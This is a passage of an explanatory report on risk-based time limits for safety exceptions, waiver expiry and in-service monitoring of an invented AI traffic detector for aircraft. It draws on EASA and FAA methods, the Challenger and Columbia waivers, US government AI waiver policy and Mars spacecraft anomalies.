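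1. The target for large aeroplanes is at most one catastrophic accident with an airworthiness cause per 10 million flight hours. Over a typical life of 60,000 hours, this is 60,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.006 accidents per aircraft.
2. EASA assigns three quarters of this to the basic design and one quarter, 0.0015, to defects that appear in service.
3. It assumes that an aircraft will go through ten such defects in its life, so each may use 0.0015 / 10 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.
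4. If a defect adds *r* catastrophic accidents per flight hour, the permitted time is *T* = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ / *r*.

For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, the method gives these limits:

| Added accidents per flight hour | Average time to correction | Calendar equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 hours | 15 months |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 750 hours | 3 months |
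| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 hours | 3 weeks |
| Above 2 × 10⁻⁶ | None | Ground the aircraft |

The last row is needed because the formula alone would permit an extreme risk for a few hours. At the cut-off, a single flight carries 20 times the target risk. Above that level, EASA sees no alternative to grounding, except perhaps for specially authorised flights to return empty aircraft to base.

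For the faulty TD-2.3, assume one encounter every ten flight hours and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a missed aircraft leads to a collision, the worst case considered earlier. The fault adds 2 percentage points to the miss rate, so *r* = 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.0001 = 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the limit is 750 hours.

The formula assumes that *r* stays constant. AEC's *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes* identifies this assumption in EASA's method. It does not hold for parts that wear out, because they fail more often as they age. Software does not wear out, but the risk from TD-2.3's fault depends on the sun. If a third of encounters face a low sun in winter, *r* rises to about 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ and the limit falls to 225 hours, or about four weeks. An exception that starts in October should use the winter figure.

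EASA also requires engineers to base the time limit on the risk to the affected aircraft. They may average the risk over the whole fleet only when nobody knows which aircraft have the defect. Suppose the exposure fault affects ten of the 40 cameras and adds a risk of 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour on those aircraft. The limit for them is about 188 hours. Averaging over all 40 aircraft would reduce the added risk to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and extend the limit to 750 hours. An operator that has not inspected its cameras would then get four times as long as one that has, so a quick inspection should be a condition of the exception.

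These limits are theoretical maximums for large passenger aeroplanes. EASA expects engineers to apply judgement, and it does not want operators to use the method to delay a repair they could make sooner without high cost or disruption. Operators must also take whatever other measures they can, such as inspections, crew drills and route restrictions, before anyone calculates the remaining risk.

### Why a large fleet needs a second limit

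If each of the operator's 40 aircraft flies 750 hours with the fault, the expected number of collisions is 40 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.006. With 4,000 aircraft it is 0.6, or about a 45% chance of at least one collision, even though each aircraft would still be within its own limit.

EASA therefore also caps the probability of a catastrophic accident anywhere in the affected fleet during the repair period at 0.1. At a risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per aircraft, a fleet of about 667 aircraft reaches the cap. For 4,000 aircraft, the cap reduces the average time allowed for repair from 750 flight hours to 125, or about 15 days. For defects with hazardous rather than catastrophic consequences, the cap is 0.5.

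For a fleet, the permitted time is the average time to repair, so the last aircraft may take longer. If the operator repaired its aircraft at an even pace, the average could be three months while the last one flew with the fault for six, exposing its passengers to twice the intended risk. A separate deadline for the last aircraft would prevent this.

The FAA's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) emphasizes the fleet more from the start. Engineers forecast how often the defect will occur across the affected aircraft, estimate the chance that it leads to an accident, and weight the result by how many of the people on board would probably die. They do this for the fleet's remaining life if nothing is repaired, and for the period while the planned repairs are being made. They also calculate the risk to an individual, because a very small fleet could have a low total risk even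 if each flight were dangerous.

For 40 new aircraft with the faulty detector and 60,000 hours ahead of each, leaving the fault alone would lead to 0.48 expected collisions, compared with 0.006 during a three-month repair period. The 0.48 figure is a good reason to require a repair, but it does not determine how quickly the operator must make it.

The 737 MAX shows how much either method depends on the estimate. After the first crash, an FAA analysis using TARAM predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life if nobody corrected the design. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. Only a few hundred of the expected thousands of aircraft were in service, so the figure implied a fairly small risk over a few months. The second crash came less than five months after the first, before the new software was ready. The estimate was probably too low because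 it depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond.

### What happens at the limit

An exception should state what the operator must do when it ends. For TD-2.3, the operator could stop using the detector, revert to an earlier version or restrict flights, for example to times when the sun is high.

Switching off an advisory system is not always the safest choice. The faulty detector still reports 97% of the aircraft it should, and the crew would lose those reports. But a crew that knows the display is off will probably look outside more carefully than one that trusts an empty screen. The miss rate alone is not enough to decide which option is safer, so the developer and the operator should study the fallback before the exception begins. Reverting to TD-2.2 would help only if that version handles the exposure fault better.

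The people who benefit from extending an exception should not be the only ones who can authorize the extension. European operators can extend most minimum-equipment-list repair intervals once, for no longer than the original interval, if events outside their control prevented the repair. They must use a procedure approved by their authority and notify the authority of each extension. British military rules involve more senior people. Under the UK government's *RA5805 Issue 6*, an airworthiness authority that wants to defer or reject a directive about an unsafe condition should seek approval from a director or sponsor. It must also make sure the duty holder or accountable manager knows, so that any effect on the risk to life can be considered.

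An extension also needs new evidence because it adds new risk. Another 750 hours with the faulty TD-2.3 would use a second share of the ten that EASA allows over an aircraft's life. Getting through the first 750 hours without a collision is weak support for an extension, because it hardly distinguishes a sound risk estimate from one that is far too low. At the estimated risk, the 40 aircraft had a 99.4% chance of having no collision in that period. If the true risk were ten times higher, the chance would still have been about 94%.

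Events that happen more often than collisions would provide better evidence. The operator could compare the display with radar data and count the aircraft the display missed in low sun. If it had missed some, and crews had flown mostly at midday, the authority would have two specific reasons to recalculate the limit.

### Challenger and Columbia

After a space shuttle flight in April 1985, engineers found that a primary O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster joints, had failed. That July, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center imposed a launch constraint, which should have blocked further launches until someone resolved the problem. The booster project manager at Marshall waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through another booster joint on Challenger, and the seven people on board died.

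The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, found that the senior managers responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint, the reason for it or the six consecutive waivers. No rule required anyone to report such waivers to every level of management. The tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed five days before the launch, although the joints were unchanged.

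NASA had also granted a longer-lasting waiver in March 1983. Its engineers had concluded that the backup seal in the booster joints might not work under some conditions, so the design no longer met the requirement to fail safely. The waiver let the shuttle keep flying and remained in force until the accident.

After the loss of Columbia in February 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme had 5,396 critical items. Of these, 4,222 were classed as items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of those had standing waivers. More than 36% of the waivers, or over 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years, which the board considered a sign that NASA was not aggressively monitoring changes in risk.

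In the accident, foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing. These old waivers did not cause it by themselves, and a postponed deadline was more directly relevant. Foam had also hit a booster in October 2002, and managers asked for an explanation by December. They later moved the deadline to February 2003, which was after Columbia's scheduled January launch.

The board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and every waiver of them. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the agency adopted this for all its spaceflight programmes. Independence deals with the pressure on project managers to keep flying, but an independent engineer can still forget a ten-year-old waiver if nothing brings it back for review.

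### Waivers for government use of AI

US government agencies have separate waivers for the AI they use in their own work. OMB Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as testing before use and continued monitoring. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work.

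The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) adopted its own policy in August. An office that wants a waiver must give a justification, the steps it has already taken, the period of the waiver and milestones for compliance. The period and milestones are a good basis for expiry, but the policy sets no maximum period and does not specify what happens when that period ends. The department's chief data and AI officer must answer in writing but has to give reasons only for a refusal, although a later investigator would more often need to understand an approval.

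The policy's heading is dated 26 August 2026, but its effective-date clause still reads "JULY XX, 2026". Offices have six months to list the AI they were already using, and the unfinished clause makes it unclear when that period ends.

Neither waiver could authorise TD-2.3. The department's policy covers its staff's use of AI on its own information systems and excludes products that regulated companies use or develop. The policy would apply to a model that FAA staff used to sort incident reports, but a detector in an airliner would still need an exception under aviation law.

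### Grounded aircraft and routine renewals

Automatic expiry can stop safe vehicles from flying because an approver is on holiday or a test laboratory is busy. EASA considers it part of its duty to the public to weigh lost flights when deciding how much extra risk to allow temporarily. Avoiding lost flights is one reason to permit a repair period, but it does not justify an indefinite one. Operators can avoid most sudden groundings by starting the renewal well before the deadline and repairing aircraft in stages. A restriction, such as no reliance on the detector in low sun, can also replace the exception when it expires, so that the aircraft can continue to fly.

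Another objection is that people will renew exceptions without thinking, and the Challenger waivers support this objection. Each waiver covered only one flight, and the same manager granted the next waiver. More frequent expiry would not have helped unless someone outside the booster project had seen the waivers or asked for new evidence.

Too many expiry dates can also overwhelm the reviewers. If NASA had reviewed the shuttle's 3,233 waivers every two years, its engineers would have had to finish six or seven every working day, and few of those reviews could have been thorough. An agency could set short periods for exceptions that expose people to more risk and review the others at major milestones or when the design changes. NASA already separates some cases by importance. Its safety chief personally decides on relief from the requirements for carrying crews, and local officials no longer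 decide a case once someone formally dissents.

Limiting the number of renewals would help too. The original authority could grant the first extension, and a more senior one the second. After that, the requirement or the design probably needs to change. NASA uses a separate "change request" to permanently change a requirement that applies to all its projects, and a regulator can revise a special condition. If TD-2.3's developer asked for a third extension, the authority should either decide openly that a 3% miss rate is acceptable and rewrite the 1.5% limit, or withdraw its approval until the corrected version is ready.

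## What evidence from service should reopen an approval?

An approval can go out of date even if nobody changes the equipment. DR-0147, the invented approval of TD-2.3, depends on assumptions about low sun and the crews' lookout that could become false in service. The developer and the operator therefore have to decide before the first flight which data to collect and which results should reopen the approval.

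### What can change in service

Conditions in service may come to differ from those in the training data. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* recommends continuously monitoring the model's inputs and outputs for data drift and concept drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because a new route crosses snow-covered ground. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. If small drones became common and the authority wanted crews to see them, the detector would have to report objects that the developer had labelled as background.

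Performance can also fall because of the hardware around a frozen model. A scratched camera cover might double the missed detections on one aircraft but barely change the average for a fleet of 40, so the operator should count misses for each aircraft as well as for the fleet.

Crews may start to use the component differently. In its paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA warns that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. Suppose the safety assessment assumed that crews overlook 1 aircraft in 1,000 in good light, but crews come to rely on the display and overlook 1 in 500. The number of aircraft that both the crew and the detector miss in good light would double, even though the detector's miss rate is the same. Ordinary flight data do not show where pilots look, so the operator would need observers in the cockpit to detect this. Too little trust is easier to measure,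 because the system can log each time a crew switches the display off.

Incidents are too rare for estimating a miss rate, but one well-recorded near-collision can reveal a cause. If the images show a white glider against snow, the developer can search its test set that same day for similar cases.

### Choosing the measurements in advance

Section C.2.2.4 of EASA's Issue 02 has two objectives for this. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies the data to record so that engineers can detect worsening trends and check the design assumptions, especially those about the operational design domain. The applicant must also protect the integrity of the data. Under SA-03, it defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. For TD-2.3, these could be:

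| Metric | Target value | Threshold | Evaluation period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters missed | 1% | 30 in 2,000 | Each block of 2,000 encounters |
| Encounters facing a low sun | 10% or less | 15% | Quarter |
| Encounters per flight hour | 0.1 | 0.15 | Quarter |
| Flights on which the crew switches the display off | 1% | 3% | Month |

EASA expects engineers to rerun the original safety assessment with service data and check whether the result still meets the safety objectives. If traffic grew from 0.1 to 0.15 encounters an hour, for example, TD-2.3 would miss an aircraft about every 560 flight hours instead of every 830, but a team that tracked only the miss rate per encounter would not notice the change.

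For aircraft, EASA suggests meeting SA-03 through a "CCMR approach". A candidate certification maintenance requirement (CCMR) is a periodic check that engineers propose during the safety assessment, usually to find a failure that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a seized backup valve. A rise in the detector's miss rate is similarly hidden. Under this approach, comparing the detector's results with an independent source could become a scheduled task, which an operator would find harder to postpone than a voluntary study.

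Binding rules already require air traffic service providers that change a system to specify, in their safety assessment, the monitoring criteria that will show whether the service still meets its safety criteria.

The later drafts keep in-service monitoring. EASA told Halldale that NPA 2025-07 would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 includes a continuous risk assessment after entry into service. SA-02 and SA-03 in Issue 02 are the safer reference until the drafts are final. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is either vague or left to developers and operators to work out. Issue 02 supports this criticism, as it gives no example of a threshold.

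### Monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence

Section C.3.2 covers monitoring by the system itself. EASA first asks, in EXP-04, for an indication of confidence in each output. The next four objectives are:

- EXP-05: monitor whether the inputs are within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution.
- EXP-06: monitor whether the outputs are within the specified performance boundaries.
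- EXP-07: monitor whether the confidence is within the specified level.
- EXP-08: include the results of all this monitoring in the recorded data.

Checking a few measured quantities against their limits is easy. EASA acknowledges that checking images can be much harder, and suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator, a separate program that estimates whether an image resembles those the model was built for. For TD-2.3, an output check could look for an aircraft that seems to jump two kilometres between images.

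The confidence score can give an early warning. The recorder could save every object that scores between 0.30 and the reporting threshold of 0.50. If that group grows, the detector may be close to missing more aircraft. This method does not help with a glider that scores 0.02, because the model is then wrong with high confidence.

EASA applies EXP-04 to EXP-09 again after each of the four kinds of change described earlier, including a move to a new processor.

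### What to record, and for whom

Under EXP-09, the applicant must provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after a flight, how the system behaved and how the crew interacted with it. EASA distinguishes three uses:

| Use | Who analyses the data | Crash-protected memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management in daily operation | Operator | Not required | Flight data monitoring |
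| Continuous safety assessment of the design | Developer or other applicant | Not required | Drift in the inputs |
| Official accident or incident investigation | Safety investigation authority | Expected for airborne systems | Flight data and cockpit voice recorders |

One recorder may serve more than one use. EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder to one inside the AI system. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue while the system operates. For daily monitoring, the data should show the time and severity of each deviation and the sequence of inputs and outputs around it. For accidents, the memory should also hold its data for a long time without power, and investigators need tools that can read the memory even when it is damaged.

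In Issue 02, the guidance on SA-02 wrongly refers applicants to "MOC EXP-04-2" for the list of recorded data. EXP-04 concerns confidence and has no such entry. The matching text is under EXP-09-2.

Keeping every image would be expensive. At ten 5-megabyte images a second, one flight hour produces 180 gigabytes, and the fleet's 120,000 hours would produce about 22,000 terabytes a year. A recorder could overwrite its oldest images but save 30 seconds around each of the year's 12,000 encounters, which would take 18 terabytes. It would also have to save some randomly chosen periods, because clips triggered only by detections would leave out the aircraft that the detector missed.

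Pilots have an interest in these recordings too. EASA says applicants may need to record crew conversations, or images of what people do at their workstations, for accident investigation. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that nobody should use pilots' data to punish them or for commercial gain, and that any use needs their specific collective consent. Its argument is practical as well as legal, because crews who fear punishment may stop reporting misses, and those reports are one of the few ways to learn of them. Removing names before the developer receives the data would address part of the concern.

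### A trigger for TD-2.3

Suppose the operator wants to know whether the miss rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. If each miss is independent, the number of misses in *n* encounters roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean *λ* = *np*, where *p* is the miss rate. The chance of at least *k* misses is

*P* = 1 − Σ e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*i* / *i*!, summed from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1.

In 500 encounters, the operator expects 5 misses at the normal rate and 10 at the doubled rate. A trigger at 10 misses has about a 3% chance of a false alarm, but only a 54% chance of catching the doubled rate. The table compares this with other choices, assuming the operator can check all 12,000 of the fleet's encounters in a year.

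| Encounters in a block | Trigger | False alarm, per block | Catches a doubled rate | False alarms a year | Time to fill a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 misses | 13% | 78% | 3.2 | 15 days |
| 500 | 10 misses | 3% | 54% | 0.8 | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 17 misses | 3% | 78% | 0.3 | 1 month |
| 2,000 | 30 misses | 2% | 96% | 0.1 | 2 months |

Lowering the trigger from 10 misses to 8 catches more real changes but produces four times as many false alarms. Larger blocks catch more real changes with fewer false alarms, but they take longer to fill. The operator can instead repeat the short block. Four blocks of 500 take the same two months as one block of 2,000. If the miss rate has doubled, the chance that at least one of the four reaches 10 misses is 96%, the same as the long block's chance of detecting the change. About half the time, the first block is enough. However, the four short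 blocks have a 12% chance of a false alarm over the two months, compared with 2% for the long block.

The operator could therefore use both the short and the long block. Ten misses in 500 encounters would start an investigation, which is easy to stop, and 30 in 2,000 would lead to a restriction. Waiting for the long block adds fairly little risk for this fleet. At the doubled rate, the detector would miss 20 extra aircraft in two months. Even if 1 miss in 10,000 led to a collision, that would add 0.002 expected collisions.

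Ten operators of the same size could fill the long block in about six days by pooling their data, so the developer is better placed to run the count than any single airline. But pooling could hide a problem at one airline, such as a bad batch of cameras, so each operator should also keep its own count.

An overall average can also hide changes in particular conditions. If the miss rate doubled only in low sun, from 5.5% to 11%, the overall rate would rise to 1.55%, and the trigger at 30 misses in 2,000 encounters would catch the change about 60% of the time. About 200 of those encounters would be in low sun, with 11 misses expected at the original rate. A separate trigger at 18 low-sun misses would catch the doubling about 85% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false alarm. Each extra trigger adds false alarms, so the developer should add them only for conditions where it already has reason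 to expect problems.

### Why misses are hard to count

These figures hold only if the operator learns of every miss. That requires an independent reference, such as ground radar, transponder signals or a person who reviews the recorded images, as does the count of failure-free flight hours. If the reference covers only one encounter in ten, the block of 500 takes five months to fill and the block of 2,000 takes 20 months.

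The reference may also leave out the aircraft that matter most. Suppose 90% of encounters involve aircraft with transponders, and the detector misses 0.6% of them. The other 10% involve gliders and other aircraft without transponders, and the detector misses 4.6% of those. The overall miss rate is 1%, but a count based on transponders gives 0.6%. If the miss rate for aircraft without transponders doubled, the overall rate would rise to almost 1.5%, but the rate based on transponders would stay at 0.6%.

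Comparing two references gives a rough estimate of how many encounters both missed. If radar detects 900 encounters, an image reviewer finds 800 and 720 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000. The lists contain 980 different encounters, so both missed about 20. This method assumes that the references miss encounters independently. A small glider is hard to find both on radar and in an image, so the number missed by both is probably higher.

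### From a report to an airworthiness directive

Suppose a crew passes very close to a glider that TD-2.3 did not display. EASA lists the steps that follow under Part 21:

1. The developer, as holder of the design approval, collects and analyses the report with others like it (point 21.A.3A(a)).
2. If the cause could make aircraft unsafe, the developer reports it to EASA (21.A.3A(b)).
3. The developer investigates (21.A.3A(c)).
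4. EASA decides whether there is an unsafe condition (21.A.3B(b)).
5. EASA determines the required action and the compliance time (21.A.3B(d)).
6. EASA issues an airworthiness directive, which operators must follow (21.A.3B(b)).

Part 21 and Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, the EU's law on occurrence reporting, set the deadlines for the early steps. These deadlines apply to events on the EU's list of occurrences that must be reported, which includes near-collisions.

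| Who | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot or other individual | Report of the event | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Operator or other organisation | Report to its authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event |
| Holder of the design approval | Report of a possible unsafe condition to EASA | 72 hours after identifying it |
| Organisation that finds a safety risk | Preliminary analysis and planned action | 30 days after the first notification |
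| Same organisation | Final analysis | In principle, three months after the first notification |

Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 also requires people involved in an accident or serious incident to notify the safety investigation authority without delay. In the US, 14 CFR 21.3 gives the design holder only 24 hours to report, with extra time at weekends and on holidays. But the US duty covers a fixed list of events, such as fires, engine failures and brake failures, and a traffic display that misses an aircraft does not clearly fit any of them.

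These deadlines suit a broken part better than a slow statistical change. The design holder's 72 hours start when it identifies a possible unsafe condition, but there is no obvious date for that when a miss rate climbs over six months. A company could keep asking for more data and never have to report. If the developer agrees with EASA in advance that 30 misses in 2,000 encounters counts as a possible unsafe condition, the 72 hours start when the count reaches 30.

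Once the trigger is reached, EASA still has to decide whether to issue a directive. Under its guidance, a condition is unsafe if it could cause deaths or greatly reduce safety margins, unless its probability is within the certification limits. Doubling TD-2.3's miss rate adds 0.1 × 0.01 × *q* collisions per flight hour, where *q* is the chance that a miss ends in a collision. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the increase is 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures. If *q* is 1 in a million, the increase equals the limit. The detector would break its 1.5% requirement at either value, and the developer would have to correct it, but the case for a directive would be much weaker at the lower one.

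If EASA issues a directive, the developer proposes the correction and EASA approves it. The directive must identify the unsafe condition, the affected aircraft, the required actions and the compliance time. EASA can derive the compliance time from the added risk, as described earlier.

### Who may act at once

An airline can protect its own flights without waiting for EASA, because it may always set a stricter limit than the approval does.

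| Action for TD-2.3 | Who may start it at once | What still needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict: no reliance on the display in low sun | The captain for one flight, the operator for its fleet | A binding restriction on other operators |
| Revert: reload TD-2.2 | The operator, if TD-2.2 is still approved for those aircraft and it has the developer's instructions | Any combination of software and camera outside the approval |
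| Investigate: retrieve images, check hashes, repeat tests | The developer and the operator | Nothing |
| Retrain: build a new version | The developer, on the ground | Installation, by a route that depends on how the change is classified |

The restriction should usually come first because, unlike retraining, it does not depend on the cause of the misses. If the misses came from scratched camera covers, adding images to the training set would take months and would not fix the covers. For image networks, EASA mentions saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output. If the map for a missed glider highlights a scratch, the scratch may have caused the miss, but the engineers would still need to clean or replace the cover and repeat the test to confirm it.

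A developer can collect evidence on a retrained version before anyone relies on it. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's latest draft allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs to collect real-world data. The developer of TD-2.4 could replay the saved encounters on the ground, or run the new version on board with its display disconnected, and compare the two versions encounter by encounter. Running it on board would require approval as an installation, even with the display disconnected.

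### Anomalies on spacecraft

A mission team records unexpected behaviour in an anomaly report. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calls its version an "incident, surprise, anomaly" report, and including surprises is useful for a trained model. A rock classifier that labels a shadow as a boulder may do no harm that day, but the team has learned something about the model that its tests did not reveal. The report should give the spacecraft clock time, the active software and model versions, recent commands and the data received. If the team closes the report without finding a cause, a manager should sign to accept the remaining risk, as NASA's risk rules require.

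A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so the spacecraft has to take the first action itself. Many spacecraft enter a safe mode, in which they stop non-essential work, point their solar panels at the Sun and wait for instructions. The team on Earth then decides whether to resume, restrict an activity or go back to an earlier software version.

Returning to an earlier version can be unsafe. Suppose engineers wrote version 5 of the rock classifier partly because dust had damaged some of the camera's pixels. Version 4 would then have to classify images that differ from those it was trained on. Before going back, the team should run version 4 on recent images, using the similar computer on Earth, and check that it still works with the other software's current settings.

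NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had a fault of this kind on Mars on 22 May 2021, although its navigation software was not a trained model. About 54 seconds into its sixth flight, the system lost one navigation image. Every later image had the wrong timestamp, so the helicopter kept correcting for errors that did not exist, tilting back and forth by more than 20 degrees. It landed safely within about 5 metres of its target, partly because its designers had given it a generous stability margin and programmed it to ignore camera images during the last part of the descent. The team suspected that taking colour pictures had caused the lost image, so they flew the next two flights without taking any, and then updated the navigation software.
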